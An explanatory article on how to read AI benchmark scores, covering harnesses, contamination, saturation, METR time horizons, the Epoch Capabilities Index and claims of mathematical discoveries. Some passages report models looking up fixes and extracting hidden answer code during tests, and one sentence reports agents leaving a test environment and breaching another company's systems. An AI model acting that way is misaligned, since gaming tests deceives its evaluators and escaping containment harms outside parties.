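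OpenAI had already shown how much these features matter. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

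Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with earlier models' scores, because those models also took the test with the Standard harness. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this mistake. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still an enormous improvement. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an intermediate score of 30.2% in July for an Anthropic model at its "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8% at "high" and 62.7% at "max".

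The 99.9% is a better guide than the 62.7% to what Astra can do for a customer. OpenAI argues that the two settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and any developer can switch them on. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, also accepts different settings for different companies, provided that they clearly state the settings and the cost.

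A harness that people write for particular tasks, however, can contain part of the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The first score depended heavily on the work of the people who wrote the harness.

### Which humans?

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person solves them all. The 100% is also not a score under the benchmark's formula, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate doesn't contradict ARC Prize's statement.

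The baseline in the formula is a typical successful player, which is a stricter standard than the average person. ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the researchers took only the people who finished it, ranked them by number of actions, and used the middle person's count as the baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

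In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools and did not compare it directly with the human results.

### Contamination and private test sets

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to it because the tasks and their original fixes are public, and developers often train models on public code.

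The most direct way to detect contamination is to get the model to reproduce the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of another model. A separate AI system judged how much of the response was specific to the task, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. Each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the key line of a repair when given only the task's ID number.

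This method can prove that a model has seen a task but not that it hasn't, since a model may have learned from an answer without being able to recite it. The number of recited tasks also isn't the number of undeserved points, because the model might have solved some of them anyway. A second method is to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls, as it did for GSM8K. The programmer with 40 bugs can avoid most of the problem by using bugs that the team fixed after the models' training data ends.

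Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. According to a blog post by Hyrax (2026), the maker of the code editor Cursor found that one model, Claude Opus 4.8, had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When the company closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently still solve most of the tasks, and its new score is just below the estimated ceiling of 75% to 77%. The account is second-hand and the company that ran the test sells a competing model, so the result needs confirmation.

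If a private test set has never been online, developers can't collect its tasks by accident and models can't look them up. But someone outside the testing organisation usually has the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for a competition. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to a company's servers to test its model. It requires the company to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked.

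OpenAI has access to much of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI paid for 300 of the questions, owns them and can see the solutions to all but 50. Readers should know this when comparing OpenAI's scores with those of its competitors, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

Keeping problems private also prevents outsiders from checking the answers, and FrontierMath's many errors went uncorrected until Epoch's own review. Developers can still train on similar tasks. If a company builds thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, its model may do well on the hidden games without getting better at unfamiliar problems in general.

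### Attempts, budget and who ran the test

A model can score much higher when it gets several attempts at each task. The software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI published a score for Astra of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). If each attempt at each task has a 70% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%. The same score could come from a model that nearly always succeeds the first time. The difference may not matter to someone who can check which attempt worked, but someone who has to get a correct result on the first try needs the single-attempt score.

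A score from a single run can also mislead. ARC Prize runs each test only once. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning effort set to "low" and 35.2% with it set to "none". Less reasoning may have helped, or one of the results may be a fluke, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

A score should also be reported with its budget. On FrontierMath, Epoch makes the model submit an answer once it has read and written 660,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. A larger limit might raise the score. On ARC-AGI-3, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but every Astra run it listed cost more, so readers should look up the actual cost rather than assume the limit applied.

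Developers usually publish the first scores for a new model, and they choose the settings. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two people who cited the page on the same day could therefore have given different numbers. Some of the changes favoured the competitor, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points.

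Independent results are usually better evidence, but they can be compared only if they measure the same thing. Astra scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use at its launch, no better than the model it replaced, but its score on ARC-AGI-3 was far higher than that model's. The index combines several kinds of work, and Astra had improved on some and got worse on others. The next day, Artificial Analysis released a new version with harder tasks, so the 61 can't be compared with later scores.

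A developer's score is best supported when an outsider repeats the test and gets the same result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, did this for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS's setup reproduced OpenAI's published numbers, and describes the hardware and software used. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score honestly, but it doesn't correct flaws in the benchmark, because a faulty test will reject the same correct code no matter who runs it.

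The right score to cite depends on the claim:

| Purpose | Score to cite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show progress from one model to another | Both models on the same version of the test, with the same harness | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness: 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Show what a system can do for a customer | The best score, with its harness and cost | 99.9% for Astra with the Provider Adapter, at $18,817 |
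| Compare AI with people | A result against a human group that the source describes | Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, with the Provider Adapter |
| Show reliability on the first try | The single-attempt score, averaged over several runs | "99.2% within four attempts" is unsuitable |
| Rank two strong coding models | Scores on tasks that have passed an audit | A three-point lead on all of SWE-bench Pro is unsuitable |
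| Report what a developer claimed | The developer's own score, with the date and a saved copy | Astra's hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed twice |

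## Measuring the rate of progress when benchmarks saturate

Two fair scores on the same benchmark can show that a newer model is better than an older one. Measuring a rate of progress takes a longer series of scores, and on many benchmarks the useful series soon ends because the best models all score near the top. An observer needs to know when a benchmark has reached that point and what to use instead.

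### When is a benchmark saturated?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably distinguishes the top models and those models are close to the highest score it seems to allow. They reject the definition people sometimes use, that a benchmark is saturated once models match the human baseline, because a test can still separate two models that both outperform people.

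Their index compares the best model with the fifth best. Each score has a standard error, which is roughly how much the score would vary if the model had faced a different sample of similar questions. For a score s on n questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The index is then

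R = (best score − fifth score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²).

If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is much larger than its standard error, the index is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues label index values from 0.01 to 0.3 "low", from 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and above 0.9 "very high".

They also replace the number of questions with its square root. Benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and using the full number would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

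The choice of sample size can change a benchmark's saturation from "high" to "low" even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92% on a benchmark with 500 questions. Using the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the sample size gives the gap a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. R is then 3/7.4, or 0.41, and the index is 0.85, which is "high". Using all 500 questions gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so R is 1.93 and the index is 0.02, which is "low".

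Akhtar and colleagues ran this check on their own data. Using the full number of questions kept the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether a given benchmark is saturated. A test of whether a three-point lead is real should use the actual number of questions. Even then, the lead in the example is 1.93 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. Comparing the two models question by question, as with the 40 bugs, might settle whether the lead is real.

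The index also ignores how high the scores are. Five models scoring between 30% and 33% on the same 500 questions would get an index of 0.95, although most of the test would remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better model could end it at any time. A tie can also depend on settings. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that the leading models of November 2026 tie at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index if Anthropic's Fable 5.2 runs at its "xhigh" setting, but Fable leads at "max".

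Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. When they considered many properties together, the most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and its number of questions, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The result for size follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. The result for age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, and the trend with age taken alone was not statistically significant.

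The study found no sign that private test sets delay saturation. However, only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Privacy may still prevent leaked questions from inflating scores, but models can saturate a private test by becoming good at the tasks.

### Why quick saturation does not prove acceleration

A benchmark can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in a year even if ability grows at a steady rate, so a jump like this doesn't by itself show that progress is speeding up. Scores stay near 0% while models are far too weak for the test and near 100% once they are far too strong for it, even if the models keep improving. In between, scores rise quickly because many of the tasks come within reach at about the same time.

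Suppose ability grows by exactly 1.5 units every quarter, and the score follows the S-shaped curve that statisticians call logistic.

| Quarter | Ability minus difficulty of the test | Score | Gain since last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −1.5 | 18% | 13 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 32 points |
| 4 | 1.5 | 82% | 32 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 13 points |

Because of the curve's shape, an observer who stopped measuring in the third quarter would report that the pace of progress had more than doubled, while one who started then would report a slowdown.

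Scores rise most steeply when the tasks are about equally difficult. This calls for caution with FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, because a tier groups hard problems together by design. Corrected answer keys were also released in June 2026, so a chart of Tier 4 scores from July 2025 to September 2026 has to use rescored results for the older models.

The way people build hard benchmarks can also exaggerate early gains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Scores therefore started very low. Some of those wrong answers were probably bad luck, and later models could get such questions right without being much better.

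Scores also rise faster than general ability when developers train models on practice tasks resembling a prominent test. To find out whether progress has accelerated, an observer needs a scale that can still measure improvement after individual tests saturate.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than the percentage they get right. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The measure has no maximum, because researchers can always add longer tasks.

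METR begins with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

Skilled professionals then do the tasks while METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, but had to estimate the lengths of some tasks.

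Next, each model attempts each task several times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is 0, so the chance of success is 50%. METR's software searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's record.

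A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task. These numbers are typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon grows from one hour to four in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

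They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are easier for AI than other tasks of the same length, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, and the slope will hardly change.

The term "time horizon" causes misunderstandings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for tracking new results, explains that the horizon is not how long a model works, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks in the range of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

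The people who set the times are also new to each task. When METR compared times on a few repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take somebody who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

### Is the straight line real?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the method almost guarantees a straight line. Long tasks are scarce, so solving one more of them multiplies a new model's horizon by some factor, and repeated multiplication looks like exponential growth. METR also prefers to test models it expects to advance the frontier. These are good reasons not to be impressed by how neatly the points fit. But the method doesn't determine how many months pass before a better model arrives, so the slope is still informative.

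A more serious difficulty is that one doubling may not represent as much improvement as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis raised this problem about scores in general, and Fithian measured it for time horizons.

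### How the starting date changes the doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its test with 228 tasks, up from 170, and twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR published doubling times for three starting dates.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
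| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old results for those models with new results for later ones. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

Someone can make progress look fast by citing 89 days or slow by citing 196, because both figures are correct for their periods. A shorter period better reflects the present, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual release has more influence. METR gave no interval for the trend from 2024.

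The new tasks also changed the estimated rate of progress. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. Time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It prefers the new set, but combining old estimates for early models with new estimates for recent ones would mix the effect of changing the tasks with changes in AI.

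In March 2026, METR corrected another mistake, in the setting that keeps the fitted curve from following random noise too closely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and the fit since 2023 now gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. Poleg, who charts the same results file, gives 188 days for the whole period. Anyone citing these figures needs to include the starting date, the version of the tasks and the date of the estimate.

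### When the tasks run out or the model cheats

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure long ones reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January version of its task collection has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of them. If a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

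Because there are so few long tasks, the result can depend on how a handful of attempts are counted. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
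|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is reasonable, but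 it can't be used as evidence about the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with a new evaluation that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation.

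### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many existing benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a single score, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch assumes that every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and every model has an ability. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve like the one in the earlier example. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch then uses a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

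A small example shows how this links tests of different difficulty. Assume that both benchmarks have the same slope.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model B took both tests, and its scores of 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one imply that the hard benchmark is about three units more difficult. Model C's 73% on the hard benchmark then puts it about four units above model A, although A and C have no test in common. On the index, the gains from A to B and from B to C are both two units, although the raw gains of 38 and 46 points make the second look larger.

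When one benchmark saturates, newer ones can therefore continue the series, as long as enough models have been tested on both. The link depends on the accuracy of those shared scores. If model B's training data had included the answers to the easy benchmark, its 88% would be too high. The hard benchmark would then look more difficult than it is, and the estimate of model C's ability would be inflated.

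Lewis's objection to benchmark scores still applies, because equal steps in the index represent equal steps in ability only if an assumption about how scores behave is true.

In mid-2026 the best ECI score was rising by about 15 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double three times a year, or every four months, which is close to METR's own figure since 2023. This only partly confirms METR's figure, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

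### A test for acceleration

For time horizons, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. If the doubling time is constant, the horizon grows by more hours each year, so progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. An observer should therefore choose the scale before looking for acceleration.

The test compares a single straight line fitted to all the data with a line that bends at a certain date and becomes steeper. The bent line will always fit at least as well, because it can also be straight. It is only a better description if it improves the fit by more than chance would explain. The best evidence is how well each line predicts the performance of models released after the line was drawn.

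The date of the bend should be chosen for a reason that doesn't come from the chart, such as the introduction of a new training method or the publication date of a forecast. Someone who tries every possible date and reports the best fit will often find a bend in random noise. If tests at 20 dates were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

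The observer also has to report the uncertainty in the change in slope. A single model far above the trend line is not enough to show acceleration, because a one-time jump can look like a faster rate. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 5 points at once. Half a year after the start, the index is up by 10 points, or 20 a year. After two years it is up by 25, or 12.5 a year, and most of the apparent acceleration has gone.

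Finally, the result should appear in a second measure that uses different tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the estimated lengths of the easier SWE-bench tasks were too short.

A measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks that models can finish would be more useful. Perplexity is one such measure. It describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. But base models haven't yet had the training that teaches them to carry out tasks, so their perplexity would miss improvements from that stage.

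### Did progress accelerate between 2024 and 2026?

METR's first report allows a fair test because it set out a prediction in March 2025. The long-term trend was for the time horizon to double every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. Researchers can now check which rate better fits models released after the report, without choosing a break date after seeing the results.

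Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. The table extends both trends from there, using four months, the middle of METR's range, for the faster one.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later | Claude Opus 4.6, about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| If the horizon doubles every seven months | 2.4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| If it doubles every four months | 4.8 hours | 8 hours |
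| METR's measurement | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |

Both models are much closer to the faster trend. The result for Opus 4.5 is not decisive on its own. Its January 2026 interval ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. If the March correction reduced that interval as much as it reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6, the lower end would be about 2.3 hours, just below the slower trend. The result for Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with a seven-month doubling time.

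Fithian's finding strengthens this result. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Models took almost two years to get from there to one hour, mostly through the range where doublings are easy. They then went from one hour to more than five in nine months, through a range where doublings are harder. If difficulty had instead been flat at the upper end, the apparent speed-up might have been an illusion.

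The evidence for a faster rate since about 2024 is therefore good, at least for software tasks that a computer can score, but the rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* projected a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that this growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power.

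It is much less clear whether progress accelerated again in 2026. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days in January and 129 in the later fit. The March correction lowered some recent values, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a further speed-up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the November results as continued exponential growth, which is also steady progress when measured in doublings.

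The strongest evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Using the company's own version of the ECI, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the rate had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

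The test for acceleration requires an interval that excludes 1, but the choice of models and dates still matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate by Anthropic was 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. As thezvi acknowledges, the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with no change of rate before or after it. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

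One company can also speed up without AI as a whole speeding up. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR attributes most of it to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Which explanation is right doesn't affect the measured rate, but it does affect how long that rate should be expected to continue.

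Naam's main evidence suggests that AI agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real work than their capability scores imply. From OpenAI's records of internal work, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. For Google's internal work, the figure is about nine minutes. Projecting capability scores onto METR's time-horizon scale gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

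Much of that gap may come from differences between the people in the comparison. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of staff who know the code, adjusting for METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The remaining gap is large and consistent with METR's observation that models do worse on messy tasks without clear feedback.

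The more important claim for the rate of progress is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Five months is a short period, and employees choose which tasks they give to AI. They probably hand over harder work as models improve, which can hold down the success rate. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks leave out much of what the employees do. In METR's November evaluation, models also had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

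## Verifying striking achievements outside standard tests

Standard tests leave out much of what people want from AI, so observers also point to real accomplishments, such as a new proof or a finished piece of software. An ability shown this way is called a revealed capability. Many of the best examples come from mathematics, because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that announced it.

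### What one success proves

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls recent mathematical results by AI "an existence proof". One success shows that a system can do something under the conditions of that attempt, but not how often it would succeed. Security incidents can also reveal capabilities. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and breached another company's systems.

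In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao turns the claim that AI can do research mathematics into a template: some AI tools can, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. People who fill in each "some" differently are making different claims. A detailed announcement of one proof can specify the tool, the task, the expense and the supervision, but not the success rate, which also depends on the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

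The date of an achievement is also a poor guide to when the ability arose. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of 2026. By August AI seemed to have all the necessary skills, but the blog's author knew of no party that an AI had organised from start to finish. An agent might have been able to do it, but only with more preparation and expense than anyone wants to put into a child's party. The author scored the prediction as unclear.

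This delay can distort estimates of the rate of progress. If a model released in January could prove ten open conjectures but nobody asks it to until September, the proofs will look like a sudden advance in September. Successes can also become more common because people make more attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), efforts to solve one well-known collection of problems with AI grew dramatically during 2025, so some of the later successes may be due to persistence rather than better models.

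An observer can narrow down when an ability appeared by giving the same task to older models with the same tools and budget. If they repeatedly fail, the ability is probably new. If one succeeds, the ability is at least as old as that model.

### Is the result correct?

Some results are easy to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain formulas can be reversed, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Anyone with algebra software can test a counterexample like this. The test doesn't show what Claude contributed, so readers depend on Alpöge's account for that.

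Most open math problems require a proof, and checking a long one can take experts months. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem almost certainly follows from the standard axioms. Somebody still has to check that the theorem, as written in Lean, matches the original problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a case where counting formal statements gave a much higher total than counting solved problems. Other researchers had run an AI agent on 353 Lean statements based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the agent had settled nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously solved. One of the other three depends on what "density" means. The agent proved the statement under one definition and disproved it under another,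 and it remains open under a third.

The lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library.

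### Is it new?

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems Erdős posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

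Weil and his colleagues deleted most of their posts, but GPT-5 had still done something useful. They could have written, "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open." That would have been a good claim about literature search, though no evidence that the model could prove new theorems.

Tao started a public record of what AI has contributed to Erdős problems. Drawing on it, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since that October. They did so mostly by finding existing papers, so citing the 100 as a count of discoveries would repeat Weil's mistake on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* repeats the record's caveats that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that mathematicians have never seriously studied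 many of the easier ones.

Problem 728 was a stronger case. Tao wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, though there were similar results with similar proofs. In most earlier cases, someone later found a published solution, so a claim of novelty should give the date of the last literature search.

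A new result may still be unimportant. Bloom has criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But he considers three solutions, including that of the unit distance problem, a watershed, because mathematicians had written many papers on those problems. He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard by August 2026.

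A new result can also owe more to earlier work than its developer acknowledges. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI initially claimed that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This weakens the claim of no recent progress, though the proofs may still be correct and new.

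### Who did the work?

Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme. A group of biologists replies that they had studied the enzyme for years and had given the model their findings. Both could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from contributing the central idea to writing a useful summary. The full conversation, including the files the biologists supplied, would show which ideas the model was given. Someone could then repeat the task without the group's findings to see how far the model gets.

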